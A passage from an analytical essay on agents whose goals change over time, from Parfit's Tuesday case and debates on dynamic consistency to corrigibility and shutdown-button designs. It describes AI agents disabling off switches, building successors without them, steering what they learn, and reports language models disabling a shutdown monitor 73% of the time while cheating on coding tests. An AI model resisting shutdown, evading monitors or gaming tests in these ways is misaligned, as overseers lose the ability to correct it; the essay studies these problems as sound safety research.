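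This is close to a moral objection that a third commenter raised. Fixing a person's future values seems harmless if the person is a single agent, but if their successive selves are separate agents, it looks a lot like brainwashing someone into agreement. An agent that does this also has to worry that others will do the same to it. The commenter thought we should usually help people get more of what they care about rather than decide what they should care about.

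Christiano mostly agreed that an inconsistent creature should respect its predecessors and successors as it respects other agents. But he found it hard to say how much respect is due to future creatures whose existence depends on what we do. If the Monday creature acts before midnight, the self that wanted joy never exists, so the creature has changed nobody's mind against their will. The charge of brainwashing is more convincing when the later self would exist anyway, with values of its own. Christiano was inclined to be generous towards the kinds of change human values have gone through over past millennia, and more cautious about new kinds.

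### Is the Tuesday self at fault?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory, is much stricter. In a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote that in his decision theory "dynamic inconsistency is Always Wrong", partly because it makes an agent unstable under reflection. Hanson had given the familiar example of wanting to commit in advance to punishing people who hurt us, but preferring to save the effort once the harm is done. Yudkowsky answered that an agent that could modify itself would remove this reluctance. In the same debate, he said that inconsistency across time should disturb us as much as inconsistency across space, since 2 + 2 can't be 4 in Dallas and 3 in Minneapolis.

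The comparison with arithmetic suits beliefs better than goals. If two people disagree about a sum, at least one is wrong, but they can want different things without either making a mistake. Christiano sees the Monday and Tuesday creatures in much the same way. He accepts that an unstable agent wants to change itself, since that is what instability means. That desire gives the Monday self a reason to act, but it doesn't give the Tuesday self a further reason to help Monday's projects. Yudkowsky's self-modifying agent would have made the change on Monday, so his answer to Hanson doesn't show what an unmodified Tuesday self should do.

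In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni defends a position like Christiano's using Brian Hedden's time-slice rationality, which treats a person at two different times as two decision-makers. The later one has to choose well from its own perspective, and has no obligation to avoid a loss that their choices jointly produce. If the earlier self can bind the later one, it should. But merely intending for the later self to leave the small box doesn't bind it, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it. DiGiovanni grants that convincing oneself of updateless decision theory in advance might be useful, but worries that people overestimate what their intentions can achieve.

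Some philosophers think an agent should assess its choices as a sequence. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a review of part of Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes one of his arguments for this. If people should never choose an act they know is worse than some identifiable alternative, he argues, they should never choose a sequence of acts they know is worse than another. This argument has some force when the agent keeps one goal throughout, but much less for Christiano's creature, because its selves disagree about which sequences are worse.

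In an interview with Robert Wiblin, quoted in *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Christiano agreed that the dispute about updatelessness is largely semantic, and traced it to different uses of concepts such as "right". The creature's case supports him. Everyone can agree that its Monday self would gain by changing its Tuesday self, and that an unchanged Tuesday self would lose by giving up its day to art, without agreeing on which of these facts "rational" refers to.

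### Does wanting to be bound count against a decision theory?

If a decision theory leads people to wish they could bind themselves, that might be a fault in the theory or only a fact about their situation. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) examines a principle he finds in the work of Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. This Binding Principle holds that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

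In their example, Satan divides an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she loses 10 for being expelled from Eden. No single piece changes whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she does better by accepting each one, whatever she does about the rest. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself in advance, she could stop after 100 pieces and have almost 1.

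Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision problem, and a theory's good results there don't excuse its bad results in the original. He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories do avoid it, including one he constructs called cohesive decision theory, under which agents should do what they would initially have bound themselves to do.

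This seems to support Yudkowsky, but Meacham makes an exception that covers Christiano's creature. He says we shouldn't expect a decision theory to recommend itself to an agent who believes her utilities will change. Someone who now values only the happiness of sentient beings, but will later value only money, would prefer that her later self not follow the theory, because that self would use it to collect money at other people's expense. Her later self would be applying the same theory to different utilities, so the theory isn't at fault. The Monday creature's wish to bind or replace its Tuesday self is therefore no evidence against its decision theory.

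The transparent boxes are harder to classify. Meacham counts a version of this case against evidential decision theory because he considers a player whose utilities stay the same. If Christiano is right that seeing the empty box changes what the player cares about, the case falls under the exception. Christiano concludes that reflective stability provides little argument for leaving the small box.

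Other philosophers reach a similar verdict without supposing that her preferences change. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory that Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, calls the theory's recommendation in the transparent case "insane". Pruss (2025) admits it is odd for people to follow principles they have reason to regret having, but doesn't find this particularly telling. Yudkowsky himself gives an example in which someone has reason for such regret without having been irrational. A superintelligence threatens to kill a woman's daughter unless she chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. If she could rewrite her way of deciding, she would add an exception for that one choice.

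Cohesive decision theory would also affect the creature's behavior, but how depends on the version. In one version, agents judge their strategies by their initial utilities, so a creature that began on a Monday would keep making art on Tuesday even though it now wanted joy. It would preserve Monday's goal without a pill or a contract. In another version, agents use their current utilities and an estimate of their initial beliefs, so the creature would pursue joy on Tuesday, though it might still help its Monday self in return for earlier help. Meacham admits that it seems arbitrary to rely on the beliefs an agent happened to have first. Relying on its first goals seems just as arbitrary, since a creature that began on a Tuesday would have to pursue joy permanently.

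## Is it irrational for an agent to let its goal lapse?

By Monday's weights, Parfit's man does better if he takes the pill, and Christiano's creature does better if it stops its goal from changing at midnight. This leaves open whether an agent makes a mistake if it foresees such a change, could easily prevent it and does nothing. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that it doesn't. On their view, an agent makes a mistake only if it fails to take a required means to a goal it has. It can pursue a goal as well as any other agent until it abandons it, and doing nothing for the goal after that isn't a mistake because the agent no longer has it.

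They argue against one part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that a superintelligent AI would pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal, because they help achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro both count goal preservation as one of these intermediate goals.

In a LessWrong thread also titled *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan grants the paper's critics that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, so keeping it can be rational and usually is. He denies only that instrumental rationality requires keeping it, and he doesn't predict that AIs will drop their goals. But the convergence thesis is meant to apply to all rational agents, and if dropping a goal breaks no rule of rationality, an agent could drop its goal and still be perfectly rational.

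### Means, ends and the scope of the rule

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons). Someone who wants to own every edition of a terrible novel and tracks them down efficiently is means-rational. Ends-rationality concerns whether the collection is worth wanting, and Parfit's complaint about the man who prefers agony on a Tuesday is also about ends-rationality.

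An ends-rational agent could change its goal if it examined the goal and found no reason for it. Southan gives the example of a person whose final goal is to have consistent values, and who later decides that consistency doesn't matter in itself. Southan sets such cases aside. People who accept the convergence thesis usually also accept the orthogonality thesis, which allows a very intelligent agent to have almost any final goal. Their case for goal preservation therefore can't assume that the agent chooses its ends well, and has to rest on means-rationality alone.

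Philosophers disagree about what means-rationality requires. Suppose a woman intends to catch a train at 6 a.m., believes she will miss it unless she sets an alarm, and doesn't intend to set one. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality requires her to set the alarm because she intends to catch the train. On the wide-scope reading, it forbids only the combination of that intention, that belief and not intending to set the alarm, so she can comply either by setting the alarm or by giving up her intention to catch the train.

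On the wide-scope reading, dropping a goal is therefore an ordinary way to comply with the rule. On both readings, the rule applies only while she has the goal, so if she gives up the trip at midnight, she makes no mistake by sleeping until nine.

### Ronya's cake

In the paper's example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake when someone presents it to her. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She has no goal on Tuesday that calls for eating cake, and there was no cake to refuse on Monday night, so it is hard to find a time when she failed to do what her goal required.

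A critic on LessWrong suggested counting Ronya's failures from her point of view on Monday. If she keeps the goal, she will eat the cake and have 0 failures. If she abandons it, she will turn down a cake and have 1. Southan replied that the second count is also 0: "She fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal.'"

Each count belongs to a different goal that Ronya might have had on Monday.

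| What Ronya counts on Monday | If she keeps the goal | If she abandons it |
|---|---|---|
| cakes she turns down | 0 | 1 |
| cakes she turns down while she has the goal | 0 | 0 |
| cakes she eats while she has the goal | 1 | 0 |

Southan's answer fits the middle row, where Ronya can either keep the goal or abandon it. But the two options tie only if she is sure to succeed. If there is a 10% chance that she will be too full to eat on Tuesday, keeping the goal means an expected 0.1 failures and abandoning it means none. If she counts failures, then, she has a positive reason to get rid of any goal she might fail at. She has a reason to keep the goal if she instead counts the cakes she eats, as in the bottom row.

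Southan would probably reject the exercise, because he doesn't think of Ronya as maximising a score. He claims only that abandoning a goal doesn't dissatisfy anything, even if it doesn't satisfy anything either. He also suggests that an agent could look ahead using its current goal and judge that failure won't matter once the goal has gone. An agent could have a goal like that, but the critics object that most goals aren't like that, and Southan admits that cake isn't the best case for his argument.

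### Marian's button

Another critic replied with a simplified version of a different example from the paper. Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half done. According to the timing argument, she isn't irrational on either day.

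The critic agrees about the second day but thinks she goes wrong on the first, when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she can see that it won't be unless she goes on wanting it. Keeping her goal is therefore a necessary means to her end, just as having paint is. Someone who wants an end but refuses a necessary means to it is a standard example of a failure of means-rationality.

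The wide-scope reading doesn't help Marian much. After her decision, she intends to paint the wall, believes that she must press the button to do so, and doesn't intend to press it. The wide-scope reading forbids this combination, which lasts until the goal disappears. She could have avoided it by giving up on the wall when she made the decision, but she went on painting.

Ronya is easier to defend than Marian because her decision and the loss of her goal may be the same event. Someone who decides not to go to Paris stops intending to go in making that decision. A commenter doubted that this clears Ronya of irrationality, since an agent always initiates an action before it happens, so she must begin to abandon the goal while she still has it. Any such interval would be very short, whereas Marian's could last all day.

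Southan and colleagues call this kind of reply the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure now that it will later lack the means to its end. Marian would be irrational, for instance, if she threw away her brushes at lunchtime while still meaning to finish the wall. But they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. If Marian loses the goal of finishing the wall, her failure to finish it comes only after she has lost the goal, so she never fails to achieve a goal that she has at the time.

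Marian's critic answered that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to its goal, not if it merely fails to achieve it. Marian fails to take those means while she still has the goal. This seems right, since someone can act sensibly and fail through bad luck, or succeed without acting sensibly. If a neighbour happened to finish the wall in blue overnight, Marian would get what she had wanted, but her decision on the first day would be no more sensible.

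The reason for the exception also covers cases where the agent looks clearly irrational. Suppose a dying woman wants her house to go to her daughter and needs only to sign a will. If she doesn't sign it, her goal fails after her death, when she has no goals at all. Yet she looks clearly irrational if she wants her daughter to have the house and won't sign. Southan and colleagues can say that a will isn't a goal, so their exception doesn't cover her. But their reason for the exception, that the agent no longer has the goal when it fails, applies to her as much as to Marian.

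The paper also defends its argument against what it calls the goal-first objection. Southan refers readers to that defence, and to the answer to the delay objection, for an explanation of why Ronya never fails by her own goal.

Even if Marian is irrational at no particular moment, she may still be irrational over the two days as a whole. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum holds that this kind of irrationality is possible, an idea that Andreou (2023) examines. Someone who wants to write a book might have a good enough excuse for not writing each day, and after a decade have no book. In *Rational Powers in Action III*, Tenenbaum treats ends as actions that take time, such as baking a cake, and whose means are also spread over time. Painting a wall is such an action, so finding no fault on Monday or Tuesday may not be enough to show that Marian is rational. But unlike the would-be writer, who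 keeps the goal for the whole decade, Marian doesn't keep hers for the whole two days. Tenenbaum's idea therefore weakens the timing argument but doesn't show that she is irrational.

Even Marian's critic allows exceptions to the claim that keeping a goal is a necessary means to achieving it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes one. Normally, a paperclip maximiser considering whether to care about ecosystems instead will choose the goal that would lead to more paperclips, and so will keep the one it has. But suppose a more powerful AI kidnaps it and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it expects obeying to lead to more paperclips than refusing, its present goal favours giving that goal up. The paper connects such cases with the unsettled choice between decision theories, which may affect how a rational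 agent responds to a threat.

### Are these agents just short-sighted?

Several commenters thought the timing argument works only for an extremely short-sighted agent. One imagined a paperclip maximiser choosing between two actions. Both produce 10 paperclips immediately, but the second also changes its goal to making cakes. If the agent counts only the paperclips from its next action, the two actions are equally good and it may take either. If it counts all the paperclips it will ever make, and can make 10 per step for 100 steps, the first action is worth 1,000 paperclips and the second only 10.

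Looking two steps ahead is usually enough to break the tie, since the totals are then 20 and 10. The commenter noted an exception when the new goal would lead to an equally good second step. An agent with no wire can't make paperclips whatever its goal is, so it loses nothing by changing its goal while it waits. An agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone could also drop the condition about killing if killing people wouldn't increase its output at the next step.

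Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because the argument is about what is irrational, not about any particular utility function. He is right that the paper isn't describing agents that can't see ahead. Marian's goal takes two days and she knows exactly what will happen if she doesn't press the button, yet by the paper's account she still isn't irrational. He also accepts that "timing problem" is a poor name. It comes from an earlier version of the argument, which he changed after his supervisor persuaded him that timing wasn't the real issue.

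The commenters have a better point than the word "short-sighted" suggests. In expected utility theory, an agent acts irrationally if it chooses one option while ranking another available option higher. The far-sighted maximiser ranks 1,000 paperclips above 10, so it would be irrational to choose the second action, and nothing that happens later, including the loss of its goal, would change that. Southan and colleagues use a different standard, under which a rational agent takes the means that its goals require. An agent that has intentions but no ranking of whole futures could meet their standard, but the expected utility standard would not apply to it.

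One commenter thought the paper restated Everitt and colleagues' theorem about hedonistic agents. Southan denied this, and the cases do differ. A hedonistic agent changes its goal to get a higher score, whereas Marian expects no benefit from losing her goal, and the paper claims only that she is permitted to let it lapse.

### Goals without desires

Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. A commenter objected that this leaves out desire. An employee who tells his boss that his goal is to finish a report, but has no desire to finish it, is more or less lying. A desire makes a system choose whatever it expects to bring the desired thing about, so the system would not choose to abandon the desire, since that would prevent the desired thing from happening. Southan said that people looking for a weakness in his argument should look here, and that he was already working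 on another paper about it.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a response to work by Totschnig, uses similar reasoning to explain why a machine that cares only about maximising its utility function would never choose to alter it. This describes how a machine built that way will behave, but it doesn't show that every agent with a goal is built that way, or that an agent built differently is irrational.

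Another commenter compared final goals to Gandhi's attitude to murder. Gandhi wants to avoid murder and would also resist becoming someone who doesn't mind it. According to Southan, someone who believes that murder is wrong may have a reason not to become a murderer, but that reason depends on the moral belief. The convergence thesis is supposed to hold whether or not there are moral facts, so its supporters can't rely on that reason.

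The same commenter mentioned a pure egoist, who might protect his concern for his own pleasure without any moral belief. Southan responded by imagining three agents. Ally is an altruist who treats everyone's interests as her own, Egon cares only about his own interests, and the third is an AI that wants to destroy buildings. If someone told Southan that Ally and Egon ought to protect their goals, he would want to know why, and he doubts he would agree with the explanation.

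Southan and the commenter came close to agreement when the commenter distinguished what an agent wants from whether it judges the whole future by its present goal. Southan found it plausible that AIs will do this and so protect their goals, but pointed out that this is an assumption about how people will build them. The convergence thesis, however, was meant to cover superintelligences very different from anything we know.

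Desires differ in the same way. Some are conditional on their own survival. A man who wants ice cream this evening usually wants it only if he still feels like it by then, and he wouldn't pay to keep the craving alive. Other desires aren't conditional in this way. A father who wants his son to be safe next year wants this whether or not he will still care then, and the thought that he might stop caring would alarm him. The timing argument is convincing for conditional desires. Ronya's cake is probably a case of this kind, which may be why her decision looks so harmless. Calling a goal a desire therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which kind of desire it is.

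### Does Parfit's man have to take the pill?

Parfit's man resembles Marian more than Ronya. He starts to care about Tuesday's pain at midnight without deciding to, and the pill that would keep him indifferent works like Marian's button. Suppose the pill causes him 0.1 units of pain on Monday. Southan and colleagues would say that he may take or refuse it. If he refuses it, on Tuesday he will choose Wednesday's milder pain, but he will be acting on the weights he has then.

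But as Parfit describes him, the man gives Wednesday full weight on Monday, whatever he may think on Tuesday, so his concern is unlike a craving for ice cream. On Monday, the pill's benefit therefore matters more to him than its drawbacks. By the standard of expected utility theory, he makes a mistake that day if he doesn't take the pill and has no better option.

That last condition matters because a non-refundable deposit on the Tuesday operation might achieve the same result with less sacrifice. Even the reasoning of Marian's critic shows only that he must control Tuesday's choice somehow, not necessarily with the pill.

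A requirement of this kind may not give him a reason to act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, what it would be coherent for a person to do probably differs, at least sometimes, from what the person ought to do. Desire-based theories, such as subjectivism, imply that the man ought to take the pill. Value-based theories, which consider whether the end is worth pursuing, probably don't. Raz argues in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by making it his goal to kill him. If the man's indifference to Tuesdays is equally unable to create reasons, leaving the pill alone on Monday could be incoherent and still be what he has most reason to do.

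Southan's remarks about well-being support the same conclusion. He says that a person who abandons a goal may make a different kind of mistake, if losing the goal makes their life go worse. The paper assumes that the superintelligence has no well-being, so it can't have this reason to keep its goal. Parfit's man does have well-being, but his life goes worse if he keeps his goal.

His behavior is much easier to predict. If he acts each day on that day's weights and foresees his Tuesday choice, he will take the pill, giving up 0.1, unless he finds an option that gives up less. The timing argument gives no reason to expect anything else. It does mean that predicting this requires knowing not only that he is rational and wants to avoid pain on Wednesday, but also that he wants this on Monday regardless of what he will want on Tuesday.

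## Can an agent be built to accept a later change of goal?

Designers may want to change an agent's goal after building it. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives three reasons: they may have specified the goal badly, the agent may have learned a different one, or they may come to want something else. Shutdown is an extreme case, since it ends the agent's pursuit of any goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists corrections like these.

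The simplest design gives the agent one utility function at first and replaces it with a second on a set date or at the press of a button. An agent that foresees the switch has the same kind of reason to act as Parfit's man has on Monday. Suppose that, by its present function, finishing its task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0, and that there is a 50% chance that its operators will press the off button before it finishes. Its expected utility is 5 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button, so it will accept any loss smaller than 5 to disable it. It could also hand the task to a successor that has no button.

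The designers might try to fix this by having the agent score a history by the first function if nobody presses the button, and by a second function if somebody does. Suppose the second function gives 2 for shutdown and 0 for anything else. The agent now shuts down when told to, but it still expects only 6 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button. The designers could multiply the second function by ten, which changes none of the preferences it represents. Shutdown would then be worth 20, and the agent would give up as much as 5 units of utility to make sure somebody pressed the button.

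Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. An agent will make sacrifices to prevent shutdown if shutdown scores too low, and to bring it about if shutdown scores too high. They warn that an agent that seeks shutdown but cannot press its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it.

### A compensating term

A correction that the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2010) proposed in *Utility indifference* removes both incentives in this example. Whenever a chosen event happens, the agent's score rises by what it would have expected without the event, and falls by what it expects with it. Soares and colleagues apply the idea to two functions, $U_1$ for normal work and $U_2$ for shutdown:

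$$U(h)=\begin{cases}U_1(h)&\text{if nobody presses the button}\\ U_2(h)+f&\text{if somebody presses it}\end{cases}$$

$$f=\mathbb{E}[U_1\mid\text{no press}]-\mathbb{E}[U_2\mid\text{press}]$$

In the example, $f$ is 10 − 2 = 8.

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| nobody presses, the agent finishes the task | 10 |
| somebody presses, the agent shuts down | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| somebody presses, the agent carries on | 0 + 8 = 8 |

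The agent expects 10 with or without a press, so it won't give up anything to prevent or cause one. After a press it gets the 8 whatever it does next, so it chooses the action that ranks highest under $U_2$, which is to shut down.

Pressing the button changes the agent's behaviour but not $U$, which is a single ranking of complete histories. The press is part of the history, so $U$ can take it into account without changing, just as a constant function can treat different dates differently. The agent gives each history the same score before and after the press, so it gains nothing by replacing its later self.

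The term can differ between histories and still leave the agent indifferent to shutdown. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 30 from its task, the term for a later shutdown must be 28. Armstrong allows for such changes by comparing only histories that are identical up to the event.

The method is appealing largely because designers can use it without understanding the agent's original goal. They need to define the event precisely, so Armstrong suggests a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement. The button's signal could pass through a random process that almost always transmits it, and the designers would make the agent indifferent to whether it does. The agent then plans as if the signal will fail. This resembles the agents that ignore their own time-inconsistency, but the designers don't have to give this agent a false belief.

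### Successors without a switch

An indifferent agent has no reason to remove its off switch, but it also has no reason to give one to anything it builds. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent writes the software that runs the heavy machinery for a construction project. Suppose that making the machines stop on command takes a little longer to program and lowers the value of the task from 10 to 9.9. If somebody presses the button and the machines don't stop, $U_2$ is −100.

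| Machines | $U_1$ if nobody presses | $U_2$ if somebody presses | Term | Score either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop on command | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| don't stop | 10 | −100 | 110 | 10 |

The agent builds the machines that don't stop. The minus sign in the compensation term turns the loss of 100 into a bonus of 100, which cancels the loss, so only the 0.1 saving affects the agent's choice. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the saving is and however bad the result of a failed shutdown. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *utility indifference* calls a version of the method flawed and recommends suspicion of any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function.

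Designs of this kind are called reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A design is reflectively consistent if an agent that has it can approve of it and has no reason to remove it. It is reflectively stable if the agent would refuse to give it up and would build only successors that share it, as Parfit's man would once he has taken the pill. The indifferent agent loses nothing by building a successor that lacks its switch. It could even build another agent that pursues $U_1$ and then obey an order to shut down.

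The indifferent agent preserves $U$, which is consistent with the results about agents that preserve a constant utility function. It fails to preserve the shutdown behaviour its designers wanted, because $U$ doesn't reward that behaviour and ranks the machines without a stop higher.

*Utility indifference*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, lists three requirements: the agent should not want to prevent the switch, should not want to cause it, and should want to keep it working even if the agent can modify itself. Indifference was designed to meet the first two. Soares and colleagues add that the third can't mean keeping the switch above all else, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

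They also say that Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors, but Armstrong was less sure. In 2010 he thought an agent that improved itself would probably keep the correction, but warned that this was not automatic. In 2015 he listed successors without it among the remaining difficulties, which he hoped a small change might solve.

### Coins, bets and altered estimates

The formula with two functions has another fault, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so $\mathbb{E}[U_1\mid\text{no press}]$ is 10, and the formula's correction term raises the score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore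 builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

Armstrong's random process prevents this. The agent plans as if the signal will fail, and whether it fails is independent of the coin. The agent therefore expects 5 with or without the arm and won't give up anything to build one.

But a comment on *Double indifference is better indifference*, an online post about the method, points out that an agent that plans this way will bet at any odds that its goal will never change. It would risk a million dollars to win one dollar, because it counts only the cases in which it wins.

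The post itself is about a different weakness: an agent that knows a change is coming can gain by distorting its estimates of the expectations in the term. With accurate estimates of 10 and 2, the term is 8 and the agent scores 10 after shutdown. If it alters its estimator to give 12 and 1, the term rises to 11 and it scores 13. The agent can't distort the estimator too far, because it also uses the estimator for ordinary decisions. The post proposes a second layer of compensation to remove this gain, and shows that the layer is unnecessary if each new estimator is unbiased by the standards of the previous one.

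### Agents that steer what they learn

Some designers would rather have an agent learn its goal from people than receive it through a switch. Such an agent already has goals while it is learning, and these may lead it to influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) calls this motivated value selection. For instance, the agent might question people when they are tired, or word its questions to get the answers it wants.

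His example is an agent that is unsure whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people, and thinks each equally likely. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right. Suppose it judges its future actions by its present values, which count a cake and a death as half a unit each. If it asks, it will either bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the three deaths and get 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

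The agent could instead judge its actions by the values it will have when it acts. If both answers are equally likely, it will ask, because asking leads to either one cake or three deaths, each counted in full, for an average value of 2. But if it works out in advance that the answer will be cake, asking is worth only 1, and it prefers to stay ignorant. If it still expected that answer but could make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up as much as 1.5 to hear that cakes are right.

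Each of these two agents maximises one of the two sums from the formal models. The agent that uses its present values tends to resist learning, while the agent that uses its later values learns but tries to control what it learns.

Armstrong's remedy restricts how the agent updates its values. An agent that knows it will be told to value cake should value cake already, just as someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should be convinced today. More generally, the agent's actions should not change the probability it expects to assign to each set of values.

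Even this condition isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier, and it expects to hear that the right choice is the harder one. This news makes neither cake nor death more likely to be right, but it lowers the agent's expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so the agent avoids hearing it. The condition has to hold given any fact the agent might learn, and Armstrong says it isn't clear how to design such an agent.

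Armstrong falls back on making the agent indifferent to the change. When the agent changes from $u$ to $v$, it receives a term that subtracts the utility it expects under $v$ and adds the utility it would have expected under $u$ without the change. He proves that the agent then acts purely on $u$ before the change and purely on $v$ afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. But it does nothing to prepare for its later goal. An agent that wants paperclips today and will want staples tomorrow would use up all the wire in the world to make one more paperclip today. Armstrong considers this behavior part of the design, though he grants that it may be undesirable.

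### Ignoring how long the agent will run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole course of an agent's operation. Such an agent can prefer ten coins to five over 100 steps but has no preference between running for 100 steps and shutting down after 20. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will try to do well at every possible length and ignore how likely each length is. It therefore has no reason to give up anything to postpone shutdown.

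In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained game-playing agents and language models in this way. Their reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so the agent learns to choose between lengths at random. In small grid worlds where agents collect coins, the training worked almost perfectly by the paper's measures.

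Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent with no preference between run lengths wastes opportunities when a longer run is better. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, the agent picks at random and collects 50.5 on average. Cullen and colleagues know about this, and their measure of usefulness compares an agent only with the best possible result at the same length. *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

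The proposal also seems to cover only shutdown. If an agent will run for 100 steps whether or not its operators change its goal, the two trajectories have the same length. The agent may then prefer the trajectory in which its goal stays the same and resist the change as an ordinary agent would.

### Putting obedience above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) divides the agent's utility into five parts. They reward, in order of priority, deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent adds them up using weights chosen so that higher priorities outweigh lower ones. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference and acting without it scores −1, so if acting without approval could gain the agent at most 85 from the other parts, any weight above 42.5 on deference gives waiting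 the higher total.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. For a series of decisions, he proves an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent's learning of the five parts and its planning are both imperfect. But this theorem requires each safety margin to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest score possible in one step. One of the margins can't exceed the fourth-largest weight, which is less than a quarter of that score. The condition can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The agent would then count each step for less than a ninth as much as the one before, which would rule out most useful plans.

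Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a certain kind, including those where the agent can overwrite its own reward. His weighted sum is a single number too, so its safety must depend partly on the agent being unable to overwrite the five parts. He also stipulates that every agent the original creates inherits those parts unchanged. This keeps the successors corrigible, but it doesn't show that the original agent would choose to build them that way.

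### Agents that want what people want

An agent that already wants to satisfy people might need no special design to accept a change of goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a type of assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning about them from that person. Each of the person's actions includes an instruction to shut down or not, so the machine learns something about what it is trying to achieve from a shutdown order. The model assumes that the person's preferences about the task and about shutdown are independent.

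Thorstad makes a similar suggestion using his dog, which would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working by default but prefer to stop when asked. Its ranking of histories again stays constant, because the histories include the request. But this preference alone gives the agent a reason to avoid being asked, just as a dog may learn to eat where its owner can't see. Thorstad answers that an agent that cares about people's preferences would also take an urgent request as evidence of danger.

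Much then depends on whether the agent cares about what people want. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent whose programmers tell it to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Because it is unsure of its goal, it is willing to learn, but only by the mistaken method its programmers gave it.

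### Rewarding the agent for accepting

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify almost any goal so that the agent is rewarded for accepting changes to it. Suppose an agent must cross a tile to reach a target worth 10, and the tile triggers a shutdown request half the time. The agent can first detour to a button that disables the tile, but the detour lowers the value of reaching the target to 9. The designers first let the agent refuse requests without penalty. They then score each action by its expected value under the original goal, assuming the agent refuses, and add a small bonus, here 0.1, if it accepts.

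| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| go straight there, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| go straight there, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| make the detour, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| make the detour, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts a request if one comes. Because the agent can refuse without penalty, the detour is never worth making, and the designers don't have to list every way an agent might block a request.

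The agent is also myopic, meaning it cares only about its reward for the present action. It receives that reward when it chooses the action, so a later change of goal can't take the reward away. Under the replacement test, the agent therefore has nothing to protect. The paper proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until someone requests a change. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent has. It also matters in practice that blocking requests leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

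In one experiment, three language models had to pass coding tests that were impossible without cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When their instructions described the transformed goal instead, the rate fell to 1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, as expected, because their task was still to pass the tests. This shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but not that training would give them the goal.

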